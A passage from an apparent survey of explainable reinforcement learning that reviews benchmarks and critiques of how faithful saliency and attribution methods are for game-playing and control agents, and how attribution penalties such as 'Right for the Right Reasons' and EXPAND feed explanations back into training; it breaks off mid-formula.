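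where the divisions inside the norms are feature by feature and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Lower is better. Because the numerator divides by the original scores, a feature with a score near zero can dominate the result.

A method that gives the same map for every input gets a perfect score of 0, while a faithful method can score badly. For the vehicle whose braking force is the smaller of two sensor readings, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller reading. If the readings change from 2.0 and 2.1 to 2.1 and 2.0, all the credit correctly moves to the other sensor, because that sensor now limits the force. Policies have many such switching points, since a small change in the input can flip the action.

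### Networks with a known answer

A more direct test, used with the shape-and-digit networks, is to train a network so that only one part of the input can determine the right output. A high score anywhere else is then an error. This works well for classifiers, but Huber and colleagues consider it harder to apply to reinforcement learning agents, because there is no ready-made dataset to alter and it's unclear how an agent that plans over many steps should respond to an artificial feature.

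*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses three policies trained with different rewards for Crafter, an open-world survival game. One earned extra reward for progress towards diamonds, one earned it for a large inventory, and one lost reward for attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation of a policy and predicts its action in a state that the explanation did not cover. The faithfulness score is the share of correct predictions. In the benchmark, SHAP scores count as useful but possibly noisy evidence, while evidence from editing the state counts as reliable because the policy's response confirms it. The known rewards only partly explain a policy's behaviour, since they don't show which features decided a particular action. For example, a policy trained to avoid fights might do so by responding to monsters or to the darkness in which they appear.

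### Five methods on four Atari agents

The most thorough comparison on game-playing agents is the 2022 benchmark by Huber and colleagues. They trained a DQN agent on each of four Atari games and tested occlusion, the blur method, SARFA, RISE and LIME on 1,000 states per game. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well, and Pac-Man and Frostbite badly.

The first test randomised the layers from the output down. Most of the methods depended on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient methods in Adebayo and colleagues' tests, but the blur method was an exception. When only the output layer was randomised, its maps stayed much closer to the originals than occlusion's did. This is a bad sign, because the output layer has the most direct effect on which action the agent takes.

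Huber and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of summing the squared changes over all actions, made the maps far more dependent on the output layer. The formula for the original score may explain this. If $h$ and $h'$ are the activations just below a linear output layer with weights $W$, before and after blurring, then the original score is $\frac{1}{2}\lVert W(h-h')\rVert^2$. For random $W$ its expected value is proportional to $\lVert h-h'\rVert^2$, so the map mainly shows how much each blur changes the activations below the output layer and depends little on the output layer itself.

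LIME failed one of the three similarity measures, the one that compares edges. All its maps of a given frame use the same superpixels, so their borders match regardless of what the network does. Huber and colleagues don't consider this a real failure.

The second test was insertion. They left out deletion because it resembles the way perturbation methods produce their maps. Starting from a fully masked frame, they restored 84 pixels at a time and measured two outputs for the action being explained: its Q-value divided by its Q-value for the intact frame, and a simple estimate of its advantage, calculated as its Q-value minus the unweighted mean over all actions. They ran the test once with masked pixels set to black and once with them set to random values. The table gives the best method for each measure, with the score of randomly generated maps in brackets.

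| Game | Q-value, black fill | Advantage, black fill | Q-value, random fill | Advantage, random fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Blur 0.38 (0.40) |
| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | LIME 0.87 (0.89) |
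| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |

No method did well on every measure. With black fill, all the methods easily beat random maps. SARFA mostly scored best for the advantage, and occlusion or LIME scored best for the Q-value. This fits what the methods compute. In Pac-Man, none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at marked the on-screen score as relevant, while every other method often did. The score is a good indicator of how the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move.

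With random fill, most of the methods' lead over random maps disappeared. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat every method on advantage, but only by 0.02. The random maps' scores had standard deviations of 1.2 and 4.2 across states in those two games, so the gap is too small to conclude that the methods were worse than random, only that they were no better.

The maps in the first table used black patches for occlusion and black circles for SARFA. Huber and colleagues then made new maps with grey patches and blurred circles, and kept the other settings the same. Each cell in the next table gives the score before and after that change.

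| Game | Occlusion on Q-value, black test | Occlusion on Q-value, random test | SARFA on advantage, black test | SARFA on advantage, random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3.08 → 0.32 | 0.54 → 2.98 | 1.70 → 0.23 | −0.74 → 1.12 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 → 0.50 | 0.56 → 3.54 | 1.22 → 0.30 | 0.20 → 0.73 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 → 0.48 | −0.70 → 0.07 | 0.59 → 0.44 | 0.79 → 1.02 |
| Breakout | 3.16 → 1.99 | −0.72 → −0.83 | 0.53 → 0.21 | −0.92 → −0.40 |

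In Pac-Man and Frostbite the results were almost reversed, with the new maps doing well on the random-fill test but scoring about the same as random maps on the black-fill test. The results in Breakout were less regular, and scores there also varied most between states. A high insertion score therefore shows that a map predicts the agent's response to one kind of fill, but is little evidence that it predicts the response to other kinds. Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the methods identifies the most relevant region in general. They advise researchers to decide first whether they want to explain the choice of action or the value of the state, and which kind of change to the frame they care about.

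The agents sometimes gave a fully masked frame a higher Q-value than the real one, so part of each curve reflects arbitrary outputs on inputs unlike those seen in training. Huber and colleagues also chose each method's settings on Pac-Man using these insertion measures, so the scores for that game especially may be too high.

### Opposite results in XRL-Bench

Xiong and colleagues compared seven methods on agents for four games with numerical inputs, and five of those methods on Breakout and Pong. Their benchmark has two pairs of faithfulness measures. The first pair measures how often the agent still picks the same action after the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring features are set to zero. The second measures how much the output changes after a little random noise is added to those features. Each of the four scores is the area under a curve that plots the result against the number of features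 altered.

TabularSHAP, the paper's own method, trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent's choices and computes Shapley values for the trees. It came first in seven of the eight masking results on the numerical games. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart using four readings, the two pairs of measures lead to opposite conclusions.

| Method, on Cart Pole | Same action, top features zeroed (lower is better) | Same action, bottom features zeroed (higher is better) | Output change, noise on top features (higher is better) | Output change, noise on bottom features (lower is better) |
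|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 |

By the masking measures, TabularSHAP identified the right features and TabularLIME ranked them in the wrong order, since zeroing its top features changed the action less often than zeroing its bottom ones. The noise measures give the opposite result. Setting a reading to zero can be a large change, while small noise tests the local slope of the output, so a feature can matter much more on one test than on the other.

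Xiong and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are more faithful than perturbation methods such as SARFA. However, the noise measures favour gradient methods because a gradient predicts the effect of small changes. Xiong and colleagues also ran every method with its default settings, even though Huber and colleagues had shown that settings can matter more than the choice of method. Finally, Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's only moderate scores on the noise measures to the measures' imprecision, yet they cite the same measures as evidence against perturbation methods.

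In Pong, all five methods scored between 0.11 and 0.15 when the top-ranked pixels were set to zero, and between 0.15 and 0.17 when the bottom-ranked pixels were. Pong has six actions, so an agent choosing at random would match its original action about a sixth of the time, for a score of 0.17. Masking seems to have severely disrupted the agent's play whichever pixels it removed, leaving little difference between the two conditions for the attributions to explain.

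DeepSHAP, a Shapley method based on DeepLIFT, gave the most stable scores overall, but stability varied a lot by game. GradientSHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients, scored 0.66 in Breakout and 5.49 in Pong, while DeepSHAP scored 0.38 and 0.04.

Papers on surrogates that imitate a policy, such as TabularSHAP's trees, often report "fidelity", which Qian and colleagues define in their work on ReShap as the percentage of states in which the surrogate picks the same action as the original. Fidelity differs from the faithfulness of an attribution. If L and O each take their more likely action, L has 100% fidelity to O on the training inputs, yet an attribution computed from L would be completely wrong about O.

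TabularSHAP has helped engineers find at least one bug, in the online game *Naraka: Bladepoint*. Bots kept attacking twice before a special move that experts use after one attack. The scores for the extra attack pointed to an input that marked the special move as unavailable. Engineers traced the incorrect input to a bug that registered the bot as off the ground after an attack. Once they fixed the bug, the bots learned the expert combination.

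### Importance and return in continuous control

A feature that an agent needs should cost it reward when it's missing. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, checked whether SHAP scores predict this in six simulated control tasks, a lunar lander and five walking or swimming robots. The actions are continuous and have several dimensions, such as the torque at each joint. For feature $j$, with $A$ action dimensions, $N$ sampled observations and $\sigma_a$ the standard deviation of action $a$, they define overall importance as

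$$\mathrm{FI}_j = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\frac{1}{\sigma_a}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\phi^{(n)}_{j,a}\big|$$

They then fixed one feature at a time at its average value and ran the agent for 100 episodes. If the importance scores are informative, they should have a strong negative correlation with the return the agent still achieves.

| Task | Features | Correlation | Share of variance explained |
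|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 | 83% |
| LunarLander | 8 | −0.83 | 69% |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.69 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.53 | 28% |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 | 0% |

Hopper is a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls over. Hiding any single feature ruined its performance, whether SHAP had scored the feature high or low. In the other tasks, hiding a low-scoring feature did the most harm when the robot needed that feature to stay upright or within its safe range. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that SHAP importance is least reliable in such fragile environments, where a slight change in the action can cause a failure that the agent can't undo.

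This is not quite a test of faithfulness, because it measures return, while SHAP scores measure each feature's effect on the actions. A feature that barely changes the torque may still determine whether the robot falls, so in Hopper the scores could be accurate about the actions but useless for deciding which sensor the robot can do without. As in other masking tests, fixing a feature at its average can also produce body positions that never occur.

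In Hopper, retraining also changes the result considerably. Engelhardt and colleagues trained new agents that never had access to the hidden feature, and for eight of the 11 features these agents reached a return of about 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the agent with all features. The original policy depends on each of those eight features, but an agent can learn to do the task fairly well without any single one. They also found that hiding several features together often caused a complete breakdown even when hiding each one alone had little effect, so features that are individually unimportant may not be safe to drop together.

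Average return can hide some of the damage from losing an input. Without the reading for the angle of its front tip, Swimmer had episodes that went either very well or very badly. The remaining readings didn't show which side the tip was on, and the robot stopped moving when it acted as if the tip were on the wrong side.

### Robots and language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests on larger models mostly adapt deletion and insertion. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies them to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a language model that takes images as input, by hiding or restoring 5, 15 and 30% of the pixels. On one set of captioned photographs, the deletion scores of its own maps were 5.5, 4.8 and 2.6% lower than those of the next-best method at those levels.

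*Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) tests agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. To measure faithfulness, it hides the parts of the camera image that the attribution map highlights and records how far the log-probability of the chosen movement falls. It reports plausibility separately, as the overlap between the map and the objects mentioned in the directions.

For robot policies that take images and instructions, *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) measures whether the robot still completes its task. It divides the policy's input over an episode into blocks, then removes the top-ranked blocks (deletion) or keeps only those (insertion). Its method, which scores blocks by their effect on the whole episode, beat rankings based on the immediate change in the action, but on deletion it was not clearly better than leaving out one block at a time. Insertion scores were low for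 every method because the robot rarely succeeds with only a few blocks, and the paper uses them only to rank the methods. As in Engelhardt and colleagues' experiments, task success captures consequences that a single action doesn't, but it reflects both how the policy uses a feature and how much error the task tolerates.

These three papers each test their own method, with different outputs and different amounts hidden, so their scores can't be compared. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examines existing methods instead. It scores 116 units inside a language model, rather than parts of its input, then changes each one directly and measures the effect on the output. The size of the SHAP scores correlated modestly with the size of the effects (0.26 to 0.28). The sign of the scores had almost no relation to the direction of the effects, with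 a nonsignificant correlation of −0.05 for a linear model and no significant correlation for a small neural network. The linear model's own weights predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

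## Can an attribution show what an agent has learned?

Insertion and randomisation tests check an attribution against the network's output on particular frames, but people who draw saliency maps usually want to know more broadly what the agent has learned. In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at rows of bricks, and a strong player digs a tunnel so that the ball gets behind them. If blurring the tunnel in one frame changes the agent's logits a lot, the tunnel gets a high score, and that score may be correct. A viewer is likely to conclude from it that the agent aims at tunnels.

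That conclusion goes far beyond what the score measures. It requires the network to recognize the tunnel as a tunnel, but the network may respond only to dark pixels at that spot. It is also a prediction about what the agent will do over many frames, including frames with a tunnel somewhere else.

### Forty-six claims in 11 papers

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen surveyed how researchers use saliency maps of game-playing agents. They found 11 papers out of 90 that used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and collected 46 claims from them. Every claim interpreted the salient areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained what the agent was doing. Only three were accompanied by further experimental evidence.

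Some of the claims would be hard to test. For example, it's unclear what experiment could disprove the claim that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Nikulin and colleagues gave different explanations for similar maps from two of their Breakout agents, though either explanation could fit either agent. They suggested that one agent, which attended to the end of a finished tunnel, saw shooting through the tunnel as a good strategy. They speculated that the other, which kept attending to the top of the screen after breaking several bricks there, had no concept of a tunnel and was just aiming where it had hit before.

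One of the three supported claims provides an example of better evidence. In 2019, Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so they added a pellet right next to a path the agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated the moves it had learned.

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which concept is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should result. For Breakout, the claim would be that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore steers the ball towards it. If so, moving the tunnel sideways should also move the saliency.

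### Changing the game instead of the pixels

To test such predictions, Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. They trained agents for Breakout and Amidar with advantage actor-critic (A2C), an algorithm that trains a policy and a value estimate together. They then edited the game state and drew gradient, blur and object saliency maps of the edited states.

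Editing the game's state tests more than masking the image does. With a mask, a researcher can only test the effect of removing part of the picture. After an edit to the state, the game draws the frame as usual, so the network can't be reacting to a grey patch or smear left by a mask. The researcher can also keep a concept but change something about it, such as a tunnel's position, then let the game continue and see how the agent plays. In the driving example, the researcher would break the lamp in a simulator and see whether the vehicle still stops.

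An edited state can still be unfamiliar to the agent if the agent never reaches it in its own play. An edit can also change more than intended. For example, moving the player to test the effect of its position also changes its distance from every enemy.

In Breakout, shifting the bricks to the left made the tunnel less salient, and shifting them to the right made it more salient. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not reproduce the original pattern on the other side. These results count against the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels, but it could still aim at a tunnel in the place where it usually digs. The experiment measured saliency, not where the ball went, so the agent may have aimed at the moved tunnels even though the maps didn't highlight them.

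Amidar is a game like Pac-Man, in which the player covers a set of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Because the game is deterministic, Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent used the score to look up its next move. They changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 steps. All four changes lowered the reward, by different amounts, typically because the agent died early. However, the score's saliency over time stayed close to what it was with the display unaltered.

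The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency for each edit.

| Change to the displayed score | Object saliency | Blur saliency | Gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Same number for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counts down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

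The paper's text describes all but one of the object-saliency correlations as insignificant, but its table gives tiny p-values for three of the four. Those p-values don't mean much, since successive steps of a game are not independent. The correlations are weak in any case. The largest in the table, 0.286, accounts for about 8% of the variance, and some of that may come from the analysis itself, because the researchers froze the reward and set the saliency to zero after a death.

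The maps correctly highlighted the score as important to this agent, since tampering with it hurt the agent's play. But they did not show how the agent used the score. Object saliency is computed by hiding the digits, so there is little reason to expect it to predict how many points the agent will lose when the digits are wrong.

The third test concerned Amidar's enemies, which seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. If they did, distance and saliency would be negatively correlated. Over 1,000 frames, object saliency showed a clear negative correlation for only one of the five enemies (−0.275) and a positive one for another (0.119). (The paper's table also lists −0.298 for a third enemy, but this is probably a misprint for −0.030, which fits the listed p-value of 0.35.) When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlations ranged from −0.063 to 0.039.

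Blur saliency is a partial exception. In normal play, it had weak correlations in the expected direction for all five enemies, from −0.19 to −0.32. These mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, so they may have been caused by something associated with closeness, such as where on the board the enemies tend to approach.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them. Their experiments cover only two games and one network design, and they chose the hypotheses themselves after watching the agents play. The agents in the survey used different networks, some with memory, so the experiments don't show that the 43 claims made without further evidence are false.

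### Why equal scores allow opposite behaviour

A better saliency map may not solve the problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for some of the most popular methods, the scores alone can be no better than random guessing at predicting how a model behaves. Their main theorem covers methods that satisfy the completeness and linearity axioms, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

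Suppose, for example, that two policies, M and N, receive a vehicle's speed and the closeness $c$ of an obstacle, from 0 for far away to 1 for touching. Both ignore the speed. M's logit difference for braking is $16c - 4$. N's logit difference rises from −4 at $c = 0$ to 8 at $c = 0.4$, then falls by 4 for every further 0.1 increase in $c$.

| Closeness | M brakes with probability | N brakes with probability |
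|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 (input being explained) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.996 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.999 | 0.02 |

At $c = 0.5$, both logit differences are 4, which is 8 more than at the baseline. Speed has no effect, so Integrated Gradients and SHAP both give closeness a score of 8 and speed a score of 0 for both M and N. But if the obstacle comes a little closer, M becomes more likely to brake, while N stops braking.

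Suppose someone has to decide from the scores whether moving the obstacle closer would make braking more likely. Any fixed rule gives the same answer for both policies, so it is wrong about one of them. A rule that answers "yes" with probability $q$ is right about M with probability $q$ and about N with probability $1 - q$, which is no better than tossing a biased coin.

The general argument requires a class of models rich enough to contain pairs like M and N, a condition that Bilodeau and colleagues say neural networks easily satisfy. It also requires that the question be about behaviour near the input and that part of the baseline lie further away. The model's behaviour near the input can then differ without changing the scores, because its behaviour elsewhere can compensate.

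Policies O and L didn't have this problem, because their inputs could only be 0 or 1. The lamp's score compared a lit lamp with a dark one, which was the change of interest. For sensor readings and pixels, a score relative to a distant baseline may not show what a small change would do.

The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. The gradient does distinguish M from N, whose slopes are +16 and −40, but a third policy could also have a slope of +16 at 0.5 and turn downwards at 0.51. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formally define an explanation as informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP scores are uninformative if it could be any decision tree.

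Both results depend on how much is already known about the model. For example, if we know that a policy's slope changes by at most 10 per unit of closeness, a slope of 16 at 0.5 guarantees that the logit difference will rise by at least 1.55 between 0.5 and 0.6. Günther and colleagues likewise derive conditions under which explanations become informative. The impossibility theorem describes the worst case. Training on obstacles at every distance would probably not produce a policy like N, and the proof doesn't establish how often the scores mislead people about networks trained in the usual way.

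Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, and they show that this can work better than complex attribution methods. For M and N, one run at $c = 0.6$ is enough. Direct testing requires many runs when a question involves many features at once. For example, testing every combination of ten values for each of five features takes 100,000 runs. An attribution may still help decide which features to test first, which is close to the exploratory role that Atrey and colleagues recommend.

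### Following attributions through training

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) use attributions to track how much an agent relies on each object during training, then change the environment to test whether the attributions predict its behaviour. They call this reliance "attention", but compute it with layer-wise relevance propagation, not from attention layers.

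Their method first traces relevance from the output to the last hidden layer and keeps the units that carry 90% of it. It then traces each of those units back to the pixels and adds up the relevance on each object. For an object $o$ that covers the pixels $P_o$,

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in P_o} R^{(k)}_p(x)$$

where $X$ is a set of 50 inputs, $S$ the set of units kept, $R_k$ the relevance of unit $k$, and $R^{(k)}_p$ the relevance of pixel $p$ to that unit. The inputs stay the same throughout training, so any change in the profile must come from the weights. This removes one worry about saliency maps, that they mostly reflect edges in the picture.

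The first experiments compared A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts the distribution of returns. In Breakout, all four kinds of agent shifted their attention to the ball and paddle before their scores improved much. The bricks later ended up with about 60% of the attention in DQN and QR-DQN agents but only about 20% in A2C and PPO agents, even though QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO.

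This difference could have been an artefact. The remaining bricks are an obvious clue to the value of the state, which makes up most of a Q-value, so the profile might have differed even if the bricks had no more influence on the agent's moves. Beylier and colleagues tested the agents by changing the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall, which none of the agents attended to much, had no measurable effect.

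The profile thus correctly predicted which agents would fail, but it doesn't show what they had learned about the bricks. A network that plans around the gaps and one that has merely adapted to the colours could both fail this test.

In a second set of experiments, Beylier and colleagues built versions of Pong with the same visual style but different rewards. In one version, a second ball earned nothing, but the agents still kept some attention on it. Each agent was then tested in 100 trials where it could reach only one of two balls. Agents mostly went for the ball they attended to more, though those trained with the worthless ball still sometimes played it. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change their preferences. The training score would not have shown that agents had learned to play the worthless ball.

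The third case study used a simulated arm driven by muscles, which had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen. The agents relied more on signals from the arm's joints and muscles than on vision, perhaps because the buttons never moved. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by up to 10 cm attended significantly more to them. Beylier and colleagues take this as a sign that the original agents had overfitted to redundant information. But when the buttons never move, relying on their remembered positions works well. Testing the original agents with moved buttons would check for overfitting more directly than comparing them with agents trained on a harder task.

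The main findings for Breakout and Pong held when the researchers used gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation instead of relevance propagation. The method requires someone to choose and label the objects in advance, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss relations such as distance or speed. For example, it could show that an Amidar agent relies on enemies, but not that the agent relies on how close they are.

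### Do saliency maps help people?

A saliency map might help people predict an agent's behaviour even if it doesn't prove what the agent has learned, but the evidence is mixed. Huber and colleagues (2021) review earlier experiments and report that people who saw saliency maps predicted an image classifier's decisions better than people who didn't, though they were right only about 60% of the time. Two studies of reinforcement learning agents, by Iyer and colleagues and by Anderson and colleagues, found that maps didn't clearly help people predict the next action. When Anderson and colleagues tested how well people understood the agent's strategy, maps helped only marginally ($p = 0.086$), while showing how each type of reward contributed to the agent's choice helped significantly.

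Huber and colleagues then ran their own experiment with Pac-Man agents they had trained on different rewards. Participants watched short clips of the agents, with or without green saliency maps drawn over them. The researchers blacked out the bottom half of the screen to hide the score. Some participants saw typical moments, and others saw a varied selection of important moments, where the agent's best action had a much higher Q-value than the second-best. The participants had to say which of two agents played better and describe each agent's strategy.

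People who saw clips of important moments did significantly better on both tasks, whereas adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases. There was some evidence that the maps helped people identify what information an agent relied on, which is what saliency maps are meant to show. Huber and colleagues tested only raw heat maps, and they think a better presentation might help more.

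Part of the problem may be that any explanation of a single decision leaves out the rest of the policy. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared local and global explanations of agents that had to reach a goal without entering dangerous areas. The local explanations gave the expected reward and risk of an action, not feature scores, so the results bear only indirectly on saliency maps. The global explanation was a graph of the agent's typical situations and moves, and a third explanation added the reward and risk estimates to that graph. The 270 participants, in nine groups of 30, had to say what an agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would succeed.

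| Explanation | Correct answers, agents without a safety mechanism | Correct answers, agents with one |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 48% | 69% |
| Global | 60% | 74% |
| Both | 60% | 77% |

Participants also had to pick the safer of two agents, one with a safety mechanism and one without. For one mechanism, 40% of those with local explanations chose correctly, compared with 83% of those with the graph. For another, the figures were 93% and 90% respectively.

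## How are attributions fed back into training?

If an attribution shows that a policy brakes for the warning lamp instead of the obstacle, the developer could use it to correct the policy. Researchers have tried three ways of doing this. The first adds an *attribution penalty*, a term in the training loss that punishes importance on the wrong features. The second uses attributions to decide which parts of the training images to alter, or how much each feature should influence the policy. The third turns attributions into rewards.

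All of these methods need a judgement about which features should matter. That judgement can come from a person, another network or the network being trained. Its source is decisive for shortcut features, because the training data alone give no reason to rely on the obstacle rather than the lamp.

### A penalty on irrelevant features

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed the penalty for classifiers. A person marks features as irrelevant, so that $A_{ni}$ is 1 if feature $i$ should not matter in training example $n$, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

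$$-\sum_n \log p_{y_n}(x_n) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_n\sum_i \Big(A_{ni}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ni}}\sum_k \log p_k(x_n)\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_j \theta_j^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ (for a policy, action $k$), $y_n$ is the correct class and $\theta_j$ are the network's weights. The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers. The middle term is the penalty, which grows with the gradient on every marked feature, and the last term keeps the weights small.

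Suppose someone marks the lamp as irrelevant in both training inputs of the braking example. The table compares policies O and L with a third policy, whose logit difference, $4x_1 + 4x_2 - 4$, depends on both features.

| Policy depends on | Usual loss | Penalty before multiplying by $\lambda_1$ | Brakes for an obstacle when the lamp has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle (O) | 0.04 | 0 | 0.98 |
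| Both equally | 0.04 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Lamp (L) | 0.04 | 119 | 0.02 |

The usual loss is the same for all three, because they behave identically in training. The penalty breaks the tie in favour of O, even though the lamp never fails in the training examples.

Ross and colleagues decided against requiring large gradients on the relevant features because a correct model often has small gradients there, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Saturation is one cause of small gradients. If training doubled policy O's logit difference, the policy would brake more reliably at (1,1), but the gradient of its braking probability with respect to the obstacle would fall from 0.14 to 0.005. Requiring a large gradient would therefore push O towards braking less reliably. By contrast, a feature that should have no influence should have a gradient of zero everywhere.

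The penalty uses log-probabilities because they worked best in practice, and summing them over the classes gave slightly more stable results. The braking example suggests why. With two actions, the gradient of the sum is $1-2p$ times the gradient of the logit difference, which for L at (1,1) has a size of 7.7. The gradient of the sum therefore stays large when $p$ is near 0 or 1. It vanishes at $p = 0.5$, so the lamp's influence is not penalized when the two actions are equally likely.

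In the best-known test, Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a random corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% on ordinary digits. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and applied the penalty, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits. This is evidence that the penalty changed the network's decisions as well as its explanations, because a network that still relied on the squares would have done poorly on the test images.

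They also combined two unrelated datasets, so that four measurements of iris flowers revealed the answer to a question about breast cancer. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the flower measurements were missing from the test set. With the penalty, accuracy was almost the same whether or not they were included.

The strength of the penalty, $\lambda_1$, is hard to choose because developers normally pick such settings by testing on held-out data, which usually contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the usual loss are about the same size. An error of a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much stronger penalty the network did no better than guessing.

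Marking irrelevant features takes work, but not every training example needs marks. In a set of tiny coloured images, networks could get the right answer using either of two rules, one about the four corners and the other about the top row. Without marks, they always learned the corner rule. Switching them to the top-row rule required marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the set, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some marked images. Marks can also reduce the number of examples needed. When everything except the corners was marked as irrelevant, a network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, instead of almost 10,000. But marking the corners as irrelevant increased the amount of data needed at first, perhaps because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

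A variant of the method can be used when nobody knows in advance which features are irrelevant. It trains one network, marks the features with the largest gradients, and trains a second network that has to avoid relying on them. Repeating this produces several accurate networks that rely on different features, and an expert then picks one. On the digits, the second network reached ordinary accuracy, although some later networks relied on the grey squares again. In the braking example, the first run might produce L and the second O, and a person who knows that lamps can fail would choose O.

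The penalty can only train a network to ignore a feature. Ross and colleagues describe a hospital model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk in pneumonia patients, because the asthmatic patients in its data had received better care. Asthma in fact raises the risk. Marking it as irrelevant would stop the model from lowering its risk estimate for asthmatic patients, but would not teach it to raise the estimate. Ross and colleagues suggest penalties that specify the sign of a feature's effect as future work. The penalty also controls only the slope at each training input, not the effect of a larger change, such as the lamp going from lit to dark. Robust versions of the penalty are meant to control this as well.

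Other attributions can replace the gradient in the training loss if they are differentiable. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) tested a penalty on attention maps as a baseline for their own method. Their agent used the attention module of Nikulin and colleagues, and the penalty was the squared difference between its attention map and the regions a trainer had marked as relevant. The agent did not learn a usable policy in any of five games. The researchers suspect that matching the marked regions conflicted with earning reward, and that this kind of loss may not suit deep reinforcement learning, which is less stable than training a classifier.

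That result is only weak evidence against penalties in general. It concerns one implementation of a rival method, and that implementation also required high scores inside the marked regions, a requirement Ross and colleagues had deliberately avoided.

A person can also correct explanations during training. In *explanatory interactive learning*, the corrections become extra training examples in which the irrelevant features change and the right answer stays the same. According to Guan and colleagues, earlier work on this covered only classifiers with few input features.

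### Altering what should not matter

Guan and colleagues' own method, EXPAND, applies the same idea to Atari frames. A trainer watches recordings of the agent, judges some of its actions as good or bad, and draws boxes around the objects that matter for the decision. The software then makes several copies of each frame, blurred to different degrees everywhere except inside the boxes. (The printed formula blurs the boxes instead, but the text and the example image show that this is a slip.)

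The agent is a DQN, and the copies add to its training in two ways. First, the trainer's verdict applies to the blurred copies as well as the original. An action judged good should have the highest Q-value, and one judged bad should fall below the best alternative by a set margin. Second, the Q-values should not change when the background is blurred. With $g$ copies $\tilde{s}_j$ of a state $s$ and a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, the extra loss is

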